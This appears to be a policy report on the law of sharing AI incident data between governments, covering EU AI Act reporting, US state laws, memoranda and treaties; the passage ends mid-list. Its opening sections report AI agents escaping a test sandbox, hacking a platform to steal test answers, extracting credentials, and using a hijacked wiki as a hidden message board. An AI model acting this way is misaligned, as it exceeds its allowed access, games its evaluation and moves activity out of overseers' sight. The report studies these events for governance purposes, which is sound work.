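# The law of sharing AI incident data between governments

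## What is AI incident data, and how does it reach a government?

AI incident data is information about an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or escaped its developer's control. The developer usually holds most of this data because it runs the model and keeps the logs. Governments obtain some of it through reporting laws, agreements with companies, and intelligence work. They have reason to share it with each other because a model built in one country can have users and victims in dozens of others.

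Governments can share incident data with each other under memoranda of understanding (written statements of what they intend to do, normally not binding), treaties, and statutory provisions that let an authority pass on information it must otherwise keep confidential. Other rules restrict sharing. Legislators wrote most of these for purposes such as protecting business secrets and privacy or controlling weapons technology, and few of them were thinking of AI.

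### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had been running them without the usual safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models found an unknown flaw in the software the environment used to fetch packages, and got onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and took them from its production database. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), citing OpenAI's later technical report, adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours.

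The announcement prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, so these models did not have to break out of the test environment. The prompt had told them that they had no internet access. In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

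OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the breaches before they told the public, a Commission official said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or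 in January. The Commission's official position was that it was still assessing the replies.

So a European authority asked two American companies about an event that happened inside them, which it had the power to do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand information from providers of general-purpose models, and that Article 92 lets it go on to evaluate a model itself. A provider that stays silent or misleads the Office risks a fine, wherever it has its headquarters. In August the Commission had already sent a first round of requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

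The Commission could also have asked a government, since public authorities held some of the relevant information. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's announcement cited an evaluation of one of the models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

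Each way has drawbacks. A company can report only what it knows, and it has an interest in how the incident is portrayed. The Commission also has little power over a developer that stays off the EU market. A foreign authority may know things that the company does not, such as what other victims told the police. But the AI Act does not require it to answer the Commission, and it may have promised to keep the information secret. Whether it can lawfully disclose any of it despite that promise depends largely on which information the Commission wants.

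### The six parts of an incident file

Suppose a government has gathered everything there is to know about one such event in a single file, called the incident file. It has six parts, and a different body of law applies to each.

| Part | What it holds | What mainly guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and timeline | The first report; who knew what, and when | Confidentiality clauses in the reporting law or in a contract |
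| Technical indicators | Network addresses, names of malicious packages, the flaw that the model used | Contracts; export control for some hacking tools and know-how |
| Root-cause analysis | How training, safeguards or the test set-up led to the event | Trade-secret law; export control for some model details |
| User conversations | Prompts and replies, with account details | Data-protection law |
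| Victims' records | Copied files, customer data, statements to the police | Data-protection law; the victim's own trade secrets |
| Intelligence assessment | An agency's view of who or what lay behind the event | Classification and originator control |

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked for protection because its release would damage national security. Only people with the right clearance may read it. It is often also subject to originator control, which means the recipient may not pass it on without the consent of the body that supplied it.

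The summer's incidents would fill some parts of this file more than others. Technical indicators were shared quickly and with little legal trouble. OpenAI reported the unknown flaw to the software's vendor, and Anthropic gave its indicators to the public Python registry on which a Claude model had published a malicious package. There were almost no user conversations, because the models were interacting with a test harness and not with customers. In a case about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, the conversations would be the most important part of the file, and data-protection law would be the main obstacle to sharing them.

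OpenAI published much of its root-cause analysis, including the awkward finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Once a company has published something, trade-secret law no longer protects it, and any government may repeat it. The parts the company left out remain secret, and a foreign regulator is likely to ask for those. An incident file can also lack detail because the company is protecting victims' secrets, even when it is willing to discuss its own. Anthropic, for example, held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked.

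### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report ought to be a government's most dependable source of incident data. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws too.

In the EU everything turns on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

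- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not further define many of these words, and industry has complained about this, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

Two separate duties use the definition. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting form and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers. Specific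 deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show that they comply.

Article 73 instead binds providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, who report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the aims of this duty. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the Commission also wants the EU's approach to line up with the incident monitor and common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. This matters for sharing because two authorities that collect the same fields can compare reports far more easily.

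California's SB 53, which covers developers of frontier models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the theft leads to harm. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The third is loss of control over a model, if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. Only the fourth doesn't require confirmed harm, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception, and a lawyer could argue for or against that.

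New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model with a shorter deadline.

| Duty | Report goes to | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; under the Code of Practice 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | Applies; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for the gravest categories, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Waits on the postponed high-risk rules |
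| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines in the Article 73 row come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practitioner's guide. The Commission originally expected the duty to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators reached a provisional deal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed several high-risk deadlines to late 2027 and 2028 but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, TechStory reported. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will apply to almost no one until the high-risk rules start. For now, the European reporting duty that applies in practice is Article 55. The Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules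 and new transparency requirements* that the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those on loss of control and cyber offence.

The American duties pose a different problem for exchanges between governments because both come from state laws. A report under SB 53 goes to an emergency-services office in California, under that statute's own confidentiality rules, but the officials who would speak to the EU or China work for the federal government.

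Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covered the Hugging Face break-in. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting regime. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested instead that the incident counts as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

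It is unclear from the facts whether the exemption in Article 2(8) applies. OpenAI attributed the break-in to several models acting together, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The exemption fits the prototype, which carried out most of the break-in, much better than it fits a model that customers can use. Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had planned field trials in mind, so it doesn't easily cover a test that reached the real world by accident. Nobody has yet had to decide whether the exemption applies, because OpenAI notified the AI Office.

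Later events suggest that OpenAI reads its duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws. In another case, its agents had turned a dormant German wiki into a message board for themselves. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed a filing and declined to give its date. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the law requires a report without undue delay.

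### Goodwill, victims and spies

When companies have no legal duty to share information, governments depend on what companies choose to tell them. The AI Office was in that position until August 2026. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in the months before, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. When asked about these events, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

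AI security institutes also work largely by agreement. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models that developers let them test. They can often do this before release and learn about a model in more depth than any incident form would allow. But the developer sets terms, which may include confidentiality. An institute that has promised confidentiality cannot freely share what it learns with a colleague abroad, and if it broke that promise, it might have more trouble getting access to the next model.

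Victims are another source, and developers have less control over what they disclose. Hugging Face published its account of the attack five days before OpenAI came forward. Some of what governments know is public. The OECD runs an open monitor of AI incidents, and no one needed legal authority to share its entry on the break-in. The entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the break-in as an incident because the malfunction directly led to an attack on another company's infrastructure.

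Intelligence services may learn of an incident at a foreign laboratory from intercepted messages, an informant, or an attack crossing a network they monitor. This may be the only way for a government to find out if the developer has no duty to report to it and does not do so voluntarily. Intelligence is also the hardest incident data to pass on, because even a warning without details can reveal how the agency obtained it.

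### Events that never become a report

All of these routes assume that somebody recognises an incident when it happens. To test that assumption, Gomez and colleagues built a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response, drawing on existing AI laws and older regimes in public health, finance and aviation. An assessor works through the criteria in order, as in a flowchart, first checking whether AI helped cause the incident. The next check is whether the incident belongs to a class that warrants immediate escalation, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of developer control. The assessor then considers whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm was, and whether it crosses borders. The last criterion covers near misses.

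The framework has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is needed. The researchers then applied the framework to ten incidents, some of them in structured variants. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time.

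The framework classified five incidents as "escalate": a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, a wave of non-consensual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and the poisoning of model data across several agents. It classified two as "alert": an exposed database on an agent platform and a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent. It discarded three: an alleged ricin plot, a military targeting system (because existing rules exempt military uses), and a failure to pass on a credible warning sign.

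Gomez and colleagues found that the framework did well with sudden, severe events in which AI's role was plain, but struggled with harm that builds up. At the peak of the deepfake incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. Any one image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and only the pattern across millions reached 4 or 5. The framework caught the case because one of its criteria is used to group related incidents. SB 53 has no such provision, and the AI Act does not put one into practice. European banking rules, however, require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

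Some harms are ongoing, with no single event to report. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. One proposal is to monitor such harms as financial supervisors already monitor fraud losses, by tracking the rate and raising an alarm when it moves beyond an agreed tolerance.

The test is small, and the researchers chose the ten cases, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, so the tally of five, two and three is little evidence of how often real frameworks fail. Their reading of the statutes is more useful, and the OpenAI case supports it. All four categories in Article 3(49) require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised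 an alert, responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A warning to another government would have been most useful during those weeks. Read literally, Article 3(49) gave OpenAI nothing to report, because the escape had not yet hurt anyone.

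### Three questions for any transfer

If, for example, the AI Office held OpenAI's full root-cause analysis and an American agency asked for a copy, the Office's lawyers would have to work through three questions. They would have to repeat this for each of the other five parts of the file.

1. **Does the sender have power to disclose?** A public authority that receives information in confidence generally needs a legal basis for passing it on. A provision that supplies one is a disclosure gateway. In the AI Office's case the search starts with Article 78 of the AI Act.
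2. **Does any rule forbid it?** A gateway in one statute does not necessarily override a prohibition in another. The analysis may contain trade secrets, the name of an engineer, or a technique that falls under export control.
3. **What protects the data on arrival?** The American agency works under its own laws on public access to documents, its own courts can order disclosure, and it may wish to send the file on to a third government.

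## What do memoranda of understanding between governments commit them to?

A government that wants to share an incident file will often already have a memorandum of understanding with the receiving country. Between 2024 and 2026, the United Kingdom announced memoranda on AI safety or security with the United States, Canada, Australia and Norway, and the EU made a similar arrangement with Singapore. As far as anyone outside government can tell, none of them requires either side to hand over incident data, and none can make a disclosure lawful if the sender's own law forbids it.

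### The US–UK memorandum, clause by clause

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the US–UK memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after both countries had announced their AI safety institutes. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from a short note, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). According to the note, the institutes "intend to" do five things:

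- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- tell each other what they learn in any area of their work, as far as each country's law and their contracts allow.

The two governments also intend to work with other countries on standards for safety testing, and to build similar partnerships with them.

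Governments often keep promises that do not bind them. The joint test is the easiest item to check, and the institutes did carry one out, publishing a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

Incident data would come under the last item, since the note's phrase, "the breadth of their activities", includes almost anything an institute learns while testing a model. But the item covers only the two institutes, and neither receives the reports that the law requires from companies. The UK institute cannot even compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. So the two institutes hear about incidents mainly when a company chooses to tell them.

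This may be changing in the United States. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If that demand has a firm legal basis, the federal government will have its own incident reports that it could share.

The words "intend to" avoid creating a legal obligation. Suppose the American institute learned that a model had got into a British hospital's network and did not tell the UK. British officials would be angry and might share less in return, but the United States would not have breached any obligation under the memorandum, and the UK would have no legal claim.

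The end of the clause sets two limits. The first, "national laws and regulations", keeps each institute subject to its own country's rules. Suppose the UK institute received OpenAI's full root-cause analysis in confidence. It would owe a duty of confidence and need a lawful ground for showing the document to anyone else, which the memorandum does not supply. If the institute sent the analysis to Washington anyway and OpenAI sued, the memorandum would be no defence. The memorandum also would not authorise sharing personal data in user conversations or export-controlled technical details.

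The second limit is "contracts". Under the clause, the terms on which developers give the institutes access to their models take priority over the intention to share. A company that never signed the memorandum can therefore narrow its scope through a contract with an institute.

Both limits would apply even if the clause had left them out, because a non-binding text cannot override a statute or release a government from a contract. In the UK, even a treaty cannot change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The clause is still useful to the partner, who knows in advance that a refusal on these grounds is not a sign of bad faith.

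Under the memorandum, an institute can send anything already public, its own methods, and probably most technical indicators, if no contract covers them. It can also send its test results and the root-cause analysis if the developer consents, and getting that consent is often the simplest solution. User conversations and victims' records need a separate basis in data-protection law. An intelligence assessment would normally go from one intelligence agency to another, not through the institutes.

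The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* used broader language than the clause itself. It said that both countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. A lawyer would give that sentence little weight next to the clause.

### The missing full text

Neither government appears to have released the memorandum. The UK government's web page describes the note as a summary of "key elements" and offers no other document. Donelan gave Parliament no more detail on 16 April 2024, fifteen days after signing. Her written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeated the five items almost word for word.

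The full text might therefore contain things the note leaves out, such as contact points, handling rules, a way to end the arrangement, or even a line on incidents. It is unlikely to contain a binding duty, because both the note and the statement to Parliament describe everything as an intention.

### Whether the memorandum survived the new names

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The name changes do not end the memorandum, because the governments agreed it and the institutes only carry it out. Neither government has publicly announced that it has withdrawn.

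The best evidence that the partnership continued is a later memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal. The two governments signed it in September 2025, and it covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and the UK institute, which implies that the partnership still existed.

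The new focus is narrower, though. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists three things for the institutes: best practices in measurement and standards, a better understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and staff exchanges. It does not include the general promise to share information. The deal is not meant to alter "any existing agreements" between the two countries, so the 2024 clause presumably still applies. A CAISI official who wanted to justify sending incident data to London would do better to rely on that clause.

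It is also unclear when the 2025 deal takes effect. It becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, but the text sets no date and doesn't define substantive progress. This condition would be a problem in a binding treaty, but it does little harm in a non-binding text because officials can cooperate whether or not the text is operative.

CAISI's new remit may matter more than its new name. When the Commerce Department created CAISI out of the US AI Safety Institute, it told the new body to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore has reason to hesitate before giving a foreign regulator the details of an American company's failure. The UK AI Security Institute is an easier partner than the EU AI Office because it is not a regulator, but CAISI might still ask who else would receive the information.

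The two institutes still meet. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both countries as members of an international network that met in Seoul in July. The network has also changed its name, which used to refer to "AI Safety Institutes", to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Because the memorandum is non-binding, it can operate only if officials keep acting as it describes, which they probably do.

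### What the later texts add

None of the later texts mentions incidents, at least in the form that governments have published. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Text | Nearest it comes to incident data | Limits stated | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | Information across the breadth of the institutes' activities | Laws, regulations, contracts | Summary |
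| EU–Singapore arrangement, November 2024 | Expertise and best practices on AI safety | None in the summary | Press release |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities | National legislation, international obligations; not binding | Full text |
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Information on emerging capabilities and risks | None in the summary | Summary |
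| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Information on frontier risks; "sensitive reporting" | None in the announcement | News story |
| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | Knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Laws, policies, resources; no rights or obligations | Full text |

The UK–Canada renewal comes closest. The two governments promise to improve information-sharing, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have worked together for decades. "Reporting" here probably means what those agencies' own sources and analysts produce, which is how intelligence agencies use the word, rather than the reports that companies file. It therefore fits the intelligence assessment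 in the incident file much better than the notice or the root-cause analysis. Five Eyes channels have their own rules on classified material, and the EU and Norway are not members of the group.

The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less ambitious but clearer about its legal status. It states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The reference to domestic law makes it harder for a company or a citizen to argue in a national court that the statement entitles them to something. Cooperation under the statement depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. An institute's contracts with developers also bind it, although the statement does not list them.

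The Norwegian text still has some practical value for incidents. It involves the two countries' cyber agencies in best practices on AI security and testing, and they would be a natural route for sharing technical indicators after a hack. It also names the ministry on each side that coordinates the work, so an official with urgent information knows which ministry to contact. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) is vaguer. It sets out aims for two institutes, one of which Australia was still establishing when it published the overview.

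The EU calls its text with Singapore an administrative arrangement, a working agreement between public authorities. A senior Commission official and his counterpart from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) signed it. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), lists six areas of cooperation: information exchange, joint testing, tools and benchmarks, standards, research, and emerging trends. EUbusiness' *EU and Singapore look to reinforce digital cooperation* reports that the two sides reaffirmed the arrangement's importance at a later meeting.

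This arrangement would be a poor way to share a confidential incident file. The information exchange may include universities, think-tanks and companies, which is sensible for research but not for a developer's unpublished root-cause analysis. The AI Act requires a confidentiality arrangement before the Commission exchanges confidential information with a foreign regulator, and the announcement mentions no confidentiality terms. It also does not mention personal data. EU data-protection law allows an administrative arrangement to support transfers of personal data only if it contains suitable safeguards and a supervisory authority approves it.

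The UK and the EU plan to launch a "digital partnership" in 2027 that could cover AI safety, according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). They have not settled its structure, and their joint statement stresses "regulatory autonomy", which suggests that neither side wants obligations to the other's regulators.

Although these texts leave incidents out, governments can still share information about them, because a government needs no memorandum to tell another something it may lawfully disclose. An official could also easily read "risks" to include incidents. But none of the published texts sets a deadline for warning the other side, specifies what a warning should contain, or establishes whether the recipient may pass it on. The United States has announced a channel with China specifically for AI incidents.

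### How international law tells a treaty from a memorandum

A memorandum of understanding is legally binding if the governments intended it to create legal rights and obligations, regardless of its title. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation", and lawyers read the first phrase as a test of intention. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The EU is not a party either, since only states can join, but the same test applies in substance to its agreements.

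To decide whether governments intended to be bound, courts look at the text and the circumstances in which it was made. They give much less weight to what a minister later claims to have meant. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were an international agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude a binding agreement. The Court held that the minutes were an international agreement because he had signed a text recording commitments that his government had accepted.

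A memorandum of understanding can be a treaty. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed one in which each agreed not to object to the other's submissions to a UN commission on the limits of the continental shelf. Somalia later denied that it was bound. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the memorandum was a treaty, partly because its text said it "shall enter into force" upon signature, wording that states use when they intend to be bound.

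Government lawyers therefore choose their words carefully. The UK Foreign Office's guidance on treaties and memoranda says that treaties have "parties" that "shall" do things and "enter into force", while memoranda have "participants" that "will" do things and "come into effect". American lawyers are warier of "will" and often prefer "intend to". British and American officials can therefore read the same sentence differently, and expressly stating that the text is not binding avoids that disagreement.

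By this test, the Technology Prosperity Deal is plainly not a treaty. It has "participants" that "intend to" cooperate, and it disclaims any legally binding obligation. The Norwegian case is less obvious because the ministers used the treaty words "committed" and "agreed". But they committed only to "explore collaboration" in "potential areas", which is too loose to enforce, and the final paragraph confirms that it is not a treaty. The published UK–Canada announcement is a news story that repeatedly uses "we will" and has no disclaimer. A court would want to see the underlying document before treating any of it as binding.

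EU law gives another reason to look at an agreement's terms rather than its title. In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the United States under which their competition authorities would notify each other of cases and exchange information. France challenged it. The Commission argued that the agreement was merely administrative, but in 1994 the EU's Court of Justice found that it bound the Community and that the Commission had no power to conclude it alone, so the Council had to approve it afterwards. An official who signs an AI arrangement for the Commission therefore has good reason to keep it non-binding, because the Commission could not conclude one on its own if it obliged the EU to share incident data.

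A non-binding text can still have some legal effect when it is used to interpret a treaty. In a 1992 decision in an arbitration between the United States and the UK over charges at Heathrow Airport, the tribunal found that a 1983 memorandum created no separate obligations, but used it to interpret the two countries' air-services treaty. The AI memoranda would matter more if there were a treaty on AI incidents that they could be used to interpret.

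### Who has to publish what

Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in 1972 in response to secret agreements that presidents had made with other countries. The Act required the government to report only binding agreements to Congress until September 2023, when an amendment extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either congressional foreign-affairs committee asks for it in writing.

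Every month, the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and those committees the text of each qualifying instrument and a description of its legal authority. The Secretary must also publish the texts at least every 120 days, except for classified or legally exempt information. The definition of a qualifying instrument excludes non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding about sharing incident data through Five Eyes channels may fall outside the Act.

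The US–UK memorandum of 2024 came after the amendment. The Commerce Secretary signed it, so the exclusion for defence and intelligence does not obviously apply. Whether it qualifies depends on whether it has a "significant impact", which the State Department judges first. That could be argued either way, since the memorandum involves no spending and is not binding, but the Commerce Department presented it as a step in dealing with risks to national security. A committee chair who wanted the text could request it without settling whether the memorandum qualifies.

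British rules are looser. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. But the Act defines a treaty as an agreement that is binding under international law, which excludes memoranda. Ministers can therefore sign a memorandum without showing it to Parliament first. No statute requires them to publish it either, so Donelan's written statement of April 2024 was voluntary.

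Anyone can request the text of a memorandum from the UK government under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The government can refuse if disclosure would harm relations with another state, or if that state supplied the information in confidence, unless the public interest in disclosing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it.

Critics in the House of Lords have complained for years that memoranda let ministers keep important commitments away from Parliament. Their best example is the April 2022 memorandum in which the UK agreed to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Lords committee on international agreements objected that Parliament had had no chance to scrutinise it. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty to make Rwanda's assurances binding. This suggests that a government will accept treaty procedure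 for an AI agreement once it needs to rely on the other side's promise.

### Advantages and drawbacks of a non-binding text

The main advantage of a memorandum is speed. The US–UK partnership took effect on the day it was signed. A British treaty would have had to spend 21 sitting days before Parliament, which can take months around a recess. An American treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although presidents make most binding agreements without one. Officials can agree a memorandum in weeks, which is attractive for a technology that changes every few months.

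A memorandum of understanding is also easy to change. The two governments can modify the text of the Technology Prosperity Deal by a written decision, and they gave the institutes' partnership a new focus without asking a legislature. They can therefore add something small and useful, such as a common form for incident warnings, as soon as the institutes' technical staff have agreed on one.

A private memorandum lets governments settle in detail matters they may not want to publish, such as which officials handle a warning about a dangerous model and how they verify it. But developers then cannot tell where their information might end up, so they may give an institute less of it. Publishing the rules on onward transfer while keeping the contact details private would solve most of this problem.

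The drawbacks became visible in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own review (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The UK institute had relied on early access for most of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision.

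The request concerned models, not incident data. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum includes no commitment to give the UK access to American companies' models, so those clauses might not have helped even if they had been binding. The UK had no right to invoke and no tribunal to go to, and it regained access because the US government changed its mind. The UK would be in the same position if the White House asked CAISI to stop sending it incident warnings.

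This weakness exposes a memorandum to any change of policy, even without a change of government. The 2024 memorandum seems to have outlasted both governments that signed it, Rishi Sunak's in London and Joe Biden's in Washington. But the White House made its request and withdrew it less than three weeks later, under the same president whose administration had signed the Technology Prosperity Deal a year earlier.

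Governments can also abandon treaties for political reasons, but more slowly. If a treaty implies a right to withdraw but sets no notice period, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice, and the obligations continue until that period ends. The Technology Prosperity Deal also has a notice period, of 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date. But because the deal creates no obligations, either government could stop cooperating on the first day of that period.

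## Do any treaties require or allow states to exchange AI incident data?

No treaty in force in December 2026 requires governments to tell each other about AI incidents as such. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would come closest, but too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force. Crime treaties allow police and prosecutors to exchange evidence when an incident may also be an offence. Older treaties require states to report nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes, and they would apply if an AI system caused one.

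### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and democracy. It opened the Framework Convention for signature in September 2024. The EU can also join, as can eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

Under Article 25(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector.

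Article 25(2) is broader than the EU's reporting duty because it covers effects that AI "may have", so a near miss can qualify, whereas a "serious incident" under the AI Act generally requires that harm has occurred. It is also narrower, because the information must bear on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A case in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide clearly meets that test, since it involves the right to life. The Hugging Face break-in meets it less clearly because the victim was a company, although any personal data in the copied files would engage the right to privacy.

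Three exclusions limit the Convention's scope, and the Council of Europe placed all of them in Article 3:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests.
- **National defence.** Defence matters fall outside the Convention altogether.
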